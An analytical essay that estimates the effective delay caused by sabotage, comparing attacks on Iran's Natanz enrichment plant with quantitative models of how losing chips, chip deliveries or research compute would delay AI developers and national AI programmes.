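Stuxnet, malware generally attributed to the United States and Israel, took over the industrial controllers that set the centrifuges' speed. Natanz's control systems had no internet connection, so the malware probably arrived on a removable drive that a worker carried in unknowingly. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes how the attacks worked. The malware sped the centrifuges up for 15 minutes, towards the point where they would fly apart, and about a month later slowed them down for 50 minutes. The plant ran normally between attacks, and during them the malware switched off the warnings that would have alerted the operators.

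An earlier version, active by late 2007, secretly closed valves in six of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) points out that this could have damaged many machines without destroying enough of them to make the operators suspicious. The institute is a Washington research group run by David Albright, a former nuclear inspector.

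Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway, which gave the attackers good cover. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, told Albright's institute that up to 10% could fail in a year, or about 870 of the 8,692 machines installed in November 2009. Iran replaced roughly 1,000 in late 2009 or early 2010. That is a little more than normal breakage in a bad year, but most of the replaced machines seem to have failed within a few months.

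IAEA inspectors regularly counted the centrifuges. The table covers the worst-affected section of the plant, which had 18 cascades of 164 centrifuges each. Centrifuges under vacuum usually spin without any uranium inside.

| Date | Cascades enriching, whole plant | Enriching, worst section | Under vacuum, worst section | Disconnected or idle, worst section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 28 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
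| 2 November 2009 | 24 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 23 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 24 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 August 2010 | 23 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The 11 disconnected cascades held 1,804 machines, not all of which had necessarily broken. The number of cascades enriching uranium hardly changed between November and January. Either most of the cascades that dropped out had been spinning empty or, as Albright and colleagues suggest, operators had rushed replacements to the productive ones. They also found that monthly output of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, then held steady for months. Output was still well below what the plant was designed for, and after February 2010 the plant used more raw uranium per kilogram of product.

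Security researchers found the malware before Iran said anything publicly. Sergey Ulasen of VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, announced it on a security forum on 12 July 2010. In November, the IAEA reported that the number of installed centrifuges had fallen from 8,856 to 8,426 in three months and that none were receiving uranium on 16 November (The Washington Times, 2010, which had a copy of the report). The halt was brief, and Iran didn't explain it. Iran's president soon admitted that software had caused problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges.

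Even the link between Stuxnet and the broken machines is uncertain. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the speed-control equipment Stuxnet looked for, and a batch of badly made centrifuges could also have failed together. But the normal motor frequency written into the malware almost exactly matched that of Iran's machines, which makes Stuxnet the more likely explanation.

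### How long Stuxnet delayed Iran

Analysts who agreed about most of these facts reached very different conclusions. Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) compared the plant's performance before and after the attack. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, used inspection reports and the institute's studies of them in his 2013 analysis. Langner's *Stuxnet's Secret Twin* (2013) drew on his technical investigation of the malware. David Sanger reported the Obama administration's internal estimates in the *New York Times* in 2012.

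| Source | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Albright and colleagues | Slower expansion of the plant in 2010, but no delay in building up enriched uranium |
| Barzashka | No considerable setback, and possibly a net benefit to Iran |
| Lindsay | At best, a temporary slowdown in enrichment |
| Langner | About two years |
| Obama administration | 18 months to two years |

The first row combines the 2010 study with a February 2011 update, which Dawn quotes. Some early claims were higher still, at three to five years.

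Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Barzashka asked whether the plant did worse than before, and it didn't. Officials were presumably asking how much further Iran would have got without the attack. That is the right question for measuring effective delay, but answering it requires a guess about what Iran would have built. The inspectors' figures allow a rough check. About 3,900 centrifuges were enriching uranium at the time. If another 1,000 were out of use for nine months and would otherwise have worked at the plant's average rate, they would have added roughly a quarter to its output. The loss over nine months would then be a little over two months of normal production.

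A longer delay is possible if the damage held back the plant's expansion. About 4,600 centrifuges were enriching uranium in August 2009, and the number did not pass that level again until around November 2010, some 15 months later. Part of the decline came before the breakage, and Stuxnet may not have caused all of it. Still, one could defend an estimate of more than a year based on the number of working centrifuges, even though the amount of enriched uranium produced shows no delay.

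How far Stuxnet set Iran back also depended on how many centrifuges Iran could replace. Albright and colleagues estimated that it had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type, according to Iran Times. About 9,000 were already in the plant, 1,000 had broken in normal use and Stuxnet had destroyed another 1,000, which left enough materials for 1,000 to 4,000 more. The loss was serious if that estimate was right, but Iran had about 18,000 machines of this type installed by the end of 2013, so it had evidently obtained more materials than Albright's team expected. Its stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, from 839 to 8,271 kilograms, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

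Langner thought Stuxnet was designed to wear the programme down and make Iranian engineers doubt their own abilities. In his view, destroying every working centrifuge at once would not have caused a longer delay, because Iran had thousands more ready to install. The institute also reported in its 2011 update that the breakage "rattled" the Iranians, who probably didn't know its cause. Machine counts don't include any experiments engineers postponed or sound parts they threw away, so the true delay may be longer than the output figures suggest.

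Barzashka argued that the psychological effect could also help Iran. In a conclusion that The Daily Dot quotes, she says the attack made Iran more careful about protecting its sites and was badly timed, because Iran was not about to make weapons-grade uranium. Her evidence that Iran's performance improved is solid, but the claim that Iran benefited overall is weaker, because Iran might have improved just as much without Stuxnet.

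### The attacks of 2020 and 2021

The 2015 nuclear deal reduced Iran's capacity far more than Stuxnet had. Under the deal, Iran cut the number of centrifuges enriching at Natanz to 5,060 and its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year.

In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso) describes it as Israeli sabotage. An Iranian spokesman said the explosion could slow the development and production of advanced machines in the medium term. Iran announced a replacement inside a nearby mountain, able to assemble several thousand centrifuges a year, but in November 2025, more than five years after the explosion, that site was still not operating.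 Iran assembled machines elsewhere in the meantime, so the delay to the programme was evidently much shorter.

The following April, an attack cut the main and backup power to the underground plant. Albright told *The Intercept* (2021) that the saboteurs' real aim was probably to break centrifuges. Engineers can restore power quickly, but centrifuges have to slow down gradually, and a sudden loss of power can shake them apart. Intelligence officials told the *New York Times* that restoring production would take at least nine months. Reuters reported at the time that 20 cascades were enriching in the underground plant six weeks after the attack, compared with 35 to 37 before it.

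Iran responded by enriching uranium to 60% in the above-ground pilot plant, three times its previous highest level. Crisis Group records that Iran announced this less than a week after the attack and that the IAEA confirmed it the next day. The attack had left Iran with fewer working machines, but Iran used some of them to get closer to weapons-grade uranium. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms at 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

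In June 2021, drones attacked a factory at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran repaired the factory and moved some of its manufacturing to Isfahan. In February, Iran had stopped letting the IAEA monitor production, so outsiders could no longer follow it closely. Iran's parliament had ordered that restriction after the killing of a leading nuclear scientist in November 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026) notes that Iran could have made more centrifuges after 2021 than inspectors saw installed.

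### The bombing of 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Natanz on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later with its heaviest conventional bombs. The strikes destroyed the pilot plant and the power supply and probably penetrated the underground hall. Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, considered it "extremely unlikely" that centrifuges had survived at Natanz or the other two sites the Americans bombed, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*.

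Estimates of the delay, collected in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025), again ranged from months to years. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's early assessment was "maybe a few months", while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Israel's atomic energy commission said the strikes had set back Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons by many years. Grossi thought Iran could resume enrichment within months.

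Some of these estimates are for rebuilding the plants and others are for making a bomb, which Iran could do without fully rebuilding them. The uranium already at 60% may have survived, and Iran kept at least several hundred centrifuges, including some it had never installed, according to INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute. Before the strikes, US intelligence agencies thought Iran would need three to six months to make a weapon. Afterwards they thought nine months to a year, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. The bombing therefore added roughly six months to the time Iran would need once it decided to build a weapon. This can't be read as a delay to a particular date, since Iran denies planning to build one.

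The plant itself was out of action for much longer. Satellite images from November 2025 showed no repairs at Natanz, and Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran couldn't then enrich uranium in any significant way. Equipment for the plant's cooling system still lay scattered around the site, probably to protect it from another attack. Grossi could still be right, because he was describing what Iran's industry could do. Iran may have been able to restart enrichment within months but seen little point in repairing a plant that its enemies could bomb again.

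The United States and Israel bombed Natanz again after going to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. A few days into the war, the IAEA confirmed strikes on the entrances to the underground plant (Arab News, *IAEA confirms entrances to Iran’s Natanz enrichment plant were bombed*, 2026). A second attack followed on 21 March, reportedly with American bunker-busting bombs (Nuclear Engineering International). In May the US still estimated that Iran needed nine months to a year to build a weapon. Most of the American strikes had targeted conventional forces, and some analysts thought few important nuclear targets remained that bombs could destroy.

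Albright takes a more favourable view, calling the campaign "very successful" from a technical standpoint, according to Iran International's *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war* (2026). He also points out that Israel killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, whose practical experience will be hard to replace. The intelligence estimates may not fully reflect that loss.

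While inspectors are kept out, nobody outside Iran can tell whether the country is recovering faster in secret than the satellite images suggest or has no working enrichment plant at all. By November 2026, inspectors had been away from the bombed sites for 17 months. Iran had declared another enrichment plant the day before the first strikes, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next morning, but the IAEA doesn't know exactly where it is. The agency told its members that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

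### Comparing Natanz with AI training

Iran's enriched uranium, like a training checkpoint, stores the results of past work, so a project that keeps it can lose its machines without starting over. That is why the time Iran needed for a weapon rose by only about six months after it lost three enrichment plants. But Iran could only move or bury its uranium, whereas an AI developer can copy a checkpoint to several places in hours. So an attacker has a better chance of destroying stored work at an enrichment site than at a careful AI company.

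The machines are harder to compare. Iran had to build its centrifuges itself, partly from smuggled materials, and each loss used up part of a limited stock. Lost accelerators also have to be replaced, but an American developer can buy more from Nvidia, which makes around 600,000 a month. A Chinese developer can't do that, so its position is more like Iran's. Yet even Iran replaced about 1,000 machines within months, because it had designed the plant to cope with frequent breakages and had many centrifuges that weren't yet enriching.

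AI developers also expand much faster than Iran did. Iran roughly doubled its installed centrifuges of the original type between the end of 2009 and the end of 2013, which is growth of about 20% a year. At that rate, Iran would need about eight months to replace the 11.5% of its centrifuges that Stuxnet may have broken. A developer whose computing power grows 2.2-fold a year, as OpenAI's was doing in Epoch AI's analysis, would replace the same share in about two months, provided the attack didn't slow its growth.

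Frequent changes to training code also make covert sabotage harder. Stuxnet's known versions span about three years, during which Natanz kept using the same basic type of centrifuge, whereas training code can change daily. Lindsay concluded from Stuxnet that cyberattacks are harder, and defence easier, than people generally assume, because such weapons are complex to prepare. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment, and much of the equivalent knowledge about a training run would soon be out of date.

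On the other hand, a short delay may matter more in AI. Iran expanded its capacity patiently for years, so losing two months of output changed little. The leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart, so a two-month delay could change which is ahead. It is less clear whether it would change a government's plans. Iran kept enriching after every covert attack and moved more of its work underground, where later attacks were less likely to reach it.

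## From downtime to effective delay

Leading AI developers add computing power so quickly that one large loss soon becomes small relative to what they own. If a developer's stock of chips triples every year and an attack destroys nine-tenths of it, a capability that was a year away arrives about three months late, provided deliveries of new chips stay on schedule. If the attack also cuts all later deliveries by nine-tenths, the delay is about two years.

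### Effective compute

Chips are only part of what a new capability requires. Researchers keep finding better model designs, data and training methods, which let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* tracks these gains, often called algorithmic progress. Effective compute combines them with the hardware:

E = C × A

Here C is physical computing power and A is the efficiency of the algorithms compared with that at some starting date. If a new training method needs a third as much computation, A triples, and 100,000 chips can do work that used to take 300,000.

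Forecasters use effective compute to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability. In the AI Futures Project's model, a milestone such as the full automation of coding requires a certain amount of effective compute, and the model estimates when the leading developer will have it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) bases that amount partly on how much AI already speeds up software engineers. The effective delay from sabotage is how much later the developer reaches that amount. This is a simplification, since it treats ten times as many chips and ten times better algorithms as interchangeable.

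### How fast chips and algorithms improve

The available growth rates measure different things.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 2.2-fold | Epoch AI |
| Computing power used to train frontier language models | 5-fold (90% interval 4 to 6) | Epoch AI |
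| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.8-fold to 4-fold | *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* |

Chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown more slowly since. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate. OpenAI's figure comes from a rise in spending from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion a year later. Its computing power may have grown faster, by up to 3.3-fold, because a dollar spent on new chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. According to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), the AI Futures Project's model assumes growth of about 2.8-fold. Threefold is therefore a reasonable round number for a leading developer, though perhaps a little high for the industry as a whole.

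Training runs have grown faster than the stock of chips because developers have trained for longer and used a larger share of their chips for training. That can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI expected it to last another year or two in the analysis that gave the figure for OpenAI.

The range for algorithms covers three estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which means efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues put the growth at about threefold, and Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that it was fourfold. These estimates are close, but in early 2026 Epoch AI still called algorithmic progress the least understood driver of AI progress.

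They may also be out of date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. If algorithmic efficiency had been growing threefold a year, doubling the pace would make it ninefold. Outsiders can't check the estimate well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

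### Losing chips while deliveries continue

We first consider hardware alone. If a developer's computing power is C₀ today and grows by a factor of e^g a year, it will be C₀ × e^(gt) after t years. For threefold annual growth, g is ln 3, or about 1.1.

Now an attack destroys a fraction f of today's stock, but every planned delivery still arrives. From then on the developer has fC₀ less than it planned:

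C(t) = C₀ × (e^(gt) − f)

Suppose a capability requires K times today's stock. Without the attack, the developer gets there at T₀ = ln(K)/g. With it, e^(gt) has to reach K + f, which happens at T₁ = ln(K + f)/g. The difference is

effective delay = (1/g) × ln(1 + f/K)

The table assumes threefold growth. The first two rows are close to the shares of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic had at their largest sites at the end of 2025.

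| Share of stock destroyed | K = 1, within reach today | K = 3, a year away | K = 10, about two years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.5 months | 16 days | 5 days |
| 40% | 3.7 months | 6 weeks | 13 days |
| 90% | 7 months | 3 months | 4 weeks |

The delay shrinks as K rises because the number of missing chips stays the same while the stock grows. If the developer needs ten times today's stock, the lost chips are 9% of what it needs, and a stock that triples each year grows by 9% in four weeks.

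Slower growth makes every delay longer. At 2.2-fold a year, the delays in the bottom row become ten months, four months and nearly six weeks. If the attack also pushes back the whole delivery schedule, perhaps because the chips were meant for a campus that now has to be rebuilt, that time adds directly to the delay. Buying extra chips to replace the lost ones shortens the delay. If the developer replaces half of a 90% loss before it needs three times today's stock, the delay falls from three months to six or seven weeks.

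### Losing future deliveries as well

The result changes completely if growth depends on what survives. The stock is then C₀ × (1 − f) × e^(gt), and the delay is

effective delay = −ln(1 − f)/g

K cancels out, so the developer never catches up with its old schedule. With threefold annual growth, a 90% loss delays the developer by 2.1 years, whether the capability was a month or a decade away. A 40% loss delays it by 5.6 months, and a 15% loss by 1.8 months.

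The assumption of unchanged deliveries best fits a single attack on a developer that buys from an outside supplier, has already arranged financing and has other sites for the new chips. An American company that lost one campus would be roughly in that position. The assumption of proportional growth fits a developer that pays for new chips with revenue from its existing ones, or whose investors wait to see what each expansion earns before paying for the next. It also fits an attack that destroys equal shares of the chips and the supply chain, or repeated attacks that each destroy the same share of whatever the developer adds.

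Most real cases would fall in between. Let d be the fraction by which later deliveries permanently fall. The stock becomes C₀ × [(1 − d) × e^(gt) + d − f], and the same steps as before give

effective delay = (1/g) × ln[(1 + (f − d)/K)/(1 − d)]

Setting d to zero gives the formula for unchanged deliveries, and setting it equal to f gives the one for proportional growth. The table shows the delay after a 90% loss.

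| Lasting cut in deliveries | K = 3 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 months | 0.9 months |
| 20% | 4.7 months | 3.2 months |
| 50% | 8.9 months | 8.0 months |
| 90% | 25 months | 25 months |

A modest but lasting cut in chip deliveries delays a distant capability more than a large one-off loss of chips. A developer that lost no chips but received 20% fewer from then on would eventually be about 2.4 months behind, more than twice the delay from losing 90% of its chips once when K is 10.

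*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal to slow AI down deliberately, offers a rough comparison. It suggests limiting the research that makes models more capable to 15% of a developer's computing power from January 2027. In its example, that research would otherwise use 64%. It estimates that the limit would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. The proportional formula gives 1.3 years for the same cut, which is a lasting loss of 77% of the computing power for that research. The two estimates are close partly by luck, because the formula leaves out algorithms and AI's contribution to research.

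### Why the delay can be shorter than the downtime

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, so effective compute grows ninefold, and a capability needs nine times today's level. It was a year away. If an attack destroys 90% of the chips but researchers keep improving the algorithms at full speed, the developer gets there when

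e^(gt) × (e^(gt) − 0.9) = 9

This is a quadratic equation in e^(gt), and the solution is e^(gt) = 3.48, which the developer reaches after 1.14 years. The delay is about seven weeks, compared with three months when only the hardware was improving.

The delay also depends on which work loses its chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its chips among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. The paper is about where extra computing power for safety should come from, but part of its answer also applies to sabotage. In the model, taking chips from capability research delays new capabilities, but taking them from customers does not.

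The replacement chips will usually be better than the ones they replace. If performance per dollar rises 49% a year, the price of a two-year-old cluster buys 2.2 times as much computing power today. But the gain hasn't been steady. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A developer attacked just before a new generation arrives would therefore get a bigger improvement than one attacked just after.

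The next run will normally be larger too. The computing power used for frontier runs grows fivefold a year, and if all of that growth came from bigger clusters, next year's cluster could repeat a 90-day run in 18 days. The developer may not repeat the old run at all, since the larger run already planned would produce a better model.

### Why it can be longer

The seven-week estimate assumed that losing 90% of the chips did nothing to research. In practice researchers test their ideas on those same chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe the effect:

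speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With the same staff and a tenth of the research compute, research progress falls to 0.1^0.45, or 35%, of its former speed. It speeds up again as new chips arrive. Adding this slowdown to the example raises the delay from seven weeks to about three and a half months, which is longer than the delay from the hardware alone. Smaller losses slow research much less. A 40% cut in research compute slows it by about a fifth.

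Labour may not stay the same either, because AI now does some of it. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) points out that more computing power means more AI researchers as well as more parallel experiments, and that this advantage grows as AI improves. If AI did all the research and a developer lost 90% of its chips for both AI researchers and experiments, progress would fall to 10% of its former speed instead of 35%.

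Lifland and colleagues estimate that Anthropic already makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. By that estimate, if an attack left the company unable to use AI in its research for a month, it would make about 59% of its usual progress and lose about 12 days. Tadepalli thinks AI accounts for less than half of the recent acceleration, because Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more chips to test their ideas. If he is right, losing AI assistance would set the company back less than 12 days a month, but losing chips for experiments would matter more.

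Lost revenue takes longer to have an effect. Gan treats the developer's computing power as already committed, so in that model, cutting off service to customers doesn't reduce next year's chip purchases. That is probably realistic for a few months. A developer that turned away most of its customers for a year would find it harder to pay for chip deliveries or raise money, and its growth would start to depend on what had survived the attack.

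### Anthropic's six-week delay

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining amounts to a delay of two to three days, or 5–7% of the pause. That is equivalent to the company making about 94% of its normal progress during those six weeks. Anthropic would extend the pause if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

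The effect is so small because the delayed run will start with the better algorithms researchers have developed in the meantime and any additional chips that have arrived.

An attack that stopped more of the project would cause a longer delay, even with the same nominal downtime. Suppose all research halted for six weeks while chip deliveries continued. If hardware and algorithms contribute equally to effective compute, the developer would make only half its usual progress in that period, and later capabilities would arrive about three weeks late. If deliveries stopped too and the whole schedule moved back, the delay would be the full six weeks.

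Nobody will be able to measure how much later Anthropic's capabilities arrive, because nobody can know when they would have arrived without the delay. Sabotage that stopped pretraining for the same six weeks would probably delay capabilities by more than two to three days, because the developer wouldn't have had time to prepare.

### One pause and many waits

Waiting before using each new model in research causes far more delay per day of interruption. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes legally requiring such waits, initially for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

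Gould and Bostock ran both waits through the AI Futures Project's model, in which a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. Lifland's estimates for the 14-day wait are for earlier milestones and assume that the wait applies throughout AI's takeoff.

| Interruption | Capability delayed | Delay | Delay divided by one interruption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
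| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | 0.05–0.07 | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | 1 | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 2 | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | 2.6 | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | 2.1 | Gould and Bostock |

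The ratios differ mainly because the first row describes a single pause and the others describe a recurring wait. They also differ because Anthropic's pause holds up one pretraining run, while the waiting rule makes researchers use older AI throughout the period when AI is accelerating research the most. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) calls such a rule a deployment lag, because research always has to use models of at least a certain age.

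A simple calculation shows how the waits add up. Suppose a new model would make research m times as fast. If researchers have to use the old one for another w days, they lose w × (1 − 1/m) days of progress. With a 14-day wait and a model that makes research 1.5 times as fast, each wait costs 4.7 days. Three of them cost 14 days, and every further model takes the total beyond the length of a single wait. If models improve in many small steps until research is S times as fast as at the start, the losses add up to approximately

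total delay ≈ w × ln S

By this formula, a 14-day wait causes a 37-day delay when research becomes about 14 times as fast. Lifland's delays of two and four weeks correspond to research becoming 2.7 and 7.4 times as fast. The same wait delays later milestones by more because AI has sped up research further by the time they arrive. The formula captures this effect, though the AI Futures Project's model is much more detailed.

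Each wait causes little delay because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. This probably also explains why the 60-day wait has the lower ratio. The formula would predict a delay of about 159 days, but a long wait slows progress, so the newest model has a smaller lead over the one researchers are using.

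Lifland assumes that a rule requiring a 60–90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, assumptions he describes as generous to the policy. Even so, his median estimates are that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The ranges around these medians are very wide.

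Since both sets of estimates come from the same model, their broad agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Research has also sped up more this year than the model predicted. In August, even its most aggressive version put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November below 4%, and 1.7-fold is what Lifland and colleagues now estimate. Changing a single assumption can also shift the model's dates substantially. When ronbodkin had AI improve more slowly at judging which research has real value, the predicted arrival of AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything moved from June 2027 to February 2029. The estimated delays may be more reliable than the dates, since under the simple formula they depend on how much AI speeds up research in total and not on when it happens.

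A single act of sabotage that stops one run is most like Anthropic's pause, and a developer whose research continued might lose only days. Covert interference could end up more like the waiting rule. A developer that found tampering once might inspect every new model for two weeks before trusting it with research. If it did this throughout the takeoff, it would lose about a month, even if the attacker never got in again.

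## A model of strikes on a country's AI computers

A quantitative model posted on the forum LessWrong estimates how much later the United States or China would reach superintelligence if an attacker destroyed its AI computers, its supply of new chips, or both. In the model, extensive attacks cause a delay of roughly one to five years. Destroying only existing computers causes much less delay, and a government can undo much of the damage by giving the surviving chips to its leading developer.

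The post appears to date from 2026, and its author is almost certainly Felix Choussat, who writes on LessWrong about AI and weapons proliferation. His biography at AI Frontiers, an online magazine, lists earlier work on "compute-based AI deterrence" during two research fellowships. He now works at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. That connection is little reason to distrust the model's results, because they are unfavorable to Hendrycks's deterrence proposal. A longer paper explains the method in an appendix, and the code and an interactive version are public.

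### How the model works

The model starts with a target, the effective compute a developer would need to train a particular kind of AI. Each target corresponds to a milestone in the AI Futures Project's forecasts, such as superintelligence or AI that surpasses human AI researchers. The attacker wants to keep the other country below the target for as long as possible.

The target has to be in effective compute because chips alone can't reach it. *how powerful ais get cheap*, an article that uses the same approach, cites a 2023 estimate by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu that training an AI able to match human scientists might take 10³⁵ calculations. That is about ten billion times as many as for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The strike model's author expects more and better hardware to provide at most a thousandfold increase by 2030, so algorithms would have to become about ten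 million times as efficient.

The model then projects each country's computing power. It takes growth in the world total from a forecast by Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, and uses Epoch AI's data to divide that total between countries and among large and small sites. China starts with about 14% of the world's AI computing power. The model lowers this to 9% by the date of the attack, on the assumption that the United States will have partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and the renting of chips abroad.

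Another part of the model, borrowed from the AI Futures Project, calculates how fast algorithms improve given the computing power available for research. An attack on chips therefore slows research as well as training. The model produces one timeline with the attack and one without it. The difference between the dates when they reach the target is the effective delay, here for a country's leading project instead of a single run.

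The author varies four things: the share of national computing power the attacker destroys, whether chip production is also damaged, whether the attacks continue, and whether the government gives the surviving chips to one developer.

### Losing today's chips or tomorrow's

In the mildest scenario, the attacker destroys 50% to 90% of a country's existing computing power but does not attack chip production. Even a 90% loss hardly changes the timeline, because each year's new chips provide more computing power than the previous year's.

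In another scenario, the attacker damages only chip production. The author estimates that losing the plants that make and package the most advanced chips would remove more than 90% of new computing power for years, even if the makers of memory and chipmaking tools were unharmed. The resulting delay peaks at nearly ten times the delay from destroying existing computers.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar pattern. The table assumes that a country's computing power would otherwise triple every year and that the cut in deliveries is permanent. It leaves out improvements in algorithms. The figures are rough illustrations, not results from the strike model.

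| When the capability was due | Delay if 90% of present chips are lost | Delay if 90% of later deliveries are lost | Delay if both are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 3 months | 6 months | 13 months | 25 months |
| In 1 year | 3 months | 21 months | 25 months |
| In 2 years | 1 month | 24 months | 25 months |
| In 3 years | 11 days | 25 months | 25 months |

As with a single developer, losing present chips matters less the further away the capability is, while losing later deliveries matters more. Nearly all the chips the capability will need have yet to be made three years beforehand, but about three-quarters of them are already running three months beforehand. In the strike model, attacks on chip production also cause the most delay early in AI development. They stop being very useful around the time powerful models appear, which is also when a government would first have solid evidence of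 a threat.

Combining the attacks hardly raises the peak delay, in the table or in the strike model, but it keeps the delay long as the capability gets closer. Destroying the installed chips makes the country dependent on new ones again, so the damage to chip production matters even at a late stage.

The size of these delays depends on how long chip production takes to recover. Samsung and Renesas recovered from accidents within weeks or months, but most of their equipment had survived. For a destroyed plant, a better guide is Epoch AI's estimate that building a new one takes four to five years. Treating the cut as permanent is reasonable for a capability expected within that time. It overstates the delay for later capabilities, particularly if the toolmakers are still in business and a government is paying them to work faster.

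Damage to production could also hurt the attacker. Much of China's AI computing depends on legal or smuggled imports of Nvidia chips, so in the model, China also loses computing power when the plants that mainly supply American companies stop working.

### Attacks that continue

In the most severe scenario, the attacker first destroys 90% of the country's computing power and damages its chip production. The attacker then destroys 90% of the new computing power that comes into use each month. If the damaged plants deliver a tenth of the chips planned, and a tenth of those survive, the country keeps 1% of its planned additions.

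This does far more harm than a single attack, because extra chips bring diminishing returns to research. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which a project with a tenth of its research compute works at 35% of its former speed, and one with a hundredth works at 13%. Going from a tenth to a hundredth means losing only another 9% of the original chips, yet it slows research by almost the same proportion as losing the first 90%.

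The scenario is also the least realistic, because the attacker must keep finding and destroying new computers month after month while the defender fails to hide, protect or disperse them. The resulting delay is best read as an upper limit on what attacks on computing power alone could achieve.

### Why late attacks cause less than three years of delay

The summary gives a range of roughly one to five years for the delay, but in no scenario did an attack in the last year before superintelligence was due delay it by more than three years. Both can be true if the longest delays come from earlier attacks, before most of the necessary chips exist.

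The lower end of the range seems to exclude the mildest scenario. If damaged chip production causes a peak delay of at most five years, and destroying present computers causes little more than a tenth of that, the mildest scenario delays superintelligence by perhaps six or seven months at most.

Late attacks have a limited effect, partly because much of the hardware is already installed and partly because, in the model, AI is improving algorithms very quickly by then. Suppose a capability is just within reach when an attack removes 90% of a country's computing power, and no new chips ever arrive. Algorithms would have to become ten times as efficient to make up for the loss. How long this takes depends on how fast they were improving before the attack and how much the attack slows research.

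| Growth in algorithmic efficiency before the attack | Time to recover if research continues at full speed | Time to recover at 35% of the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 2.1 years | 5.9 years |
| 9-fold a year | 1.0 year | 3.0 years |

Threefold growth is close to the usual estimates of past progress, and METR's estimate for Anthropic would imply ninefold growth. New chips would reduce every figure in the table.

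But a faster AI-driven takeoff doesn't necessarily mean a shorter delay. If AI running on the destroyed chips had been doing all the research, progress would fall to about 10% of its former speed, and at that speed even the ninefold case would take more than ten years. Progress would probably speed up again, since each improvement in efficiency would let the surviving chips do more research. The delay therefore depends on how much research still needs people and how much a smaller number of AI researchers can do, which are among the hardest things in the model to estimate.

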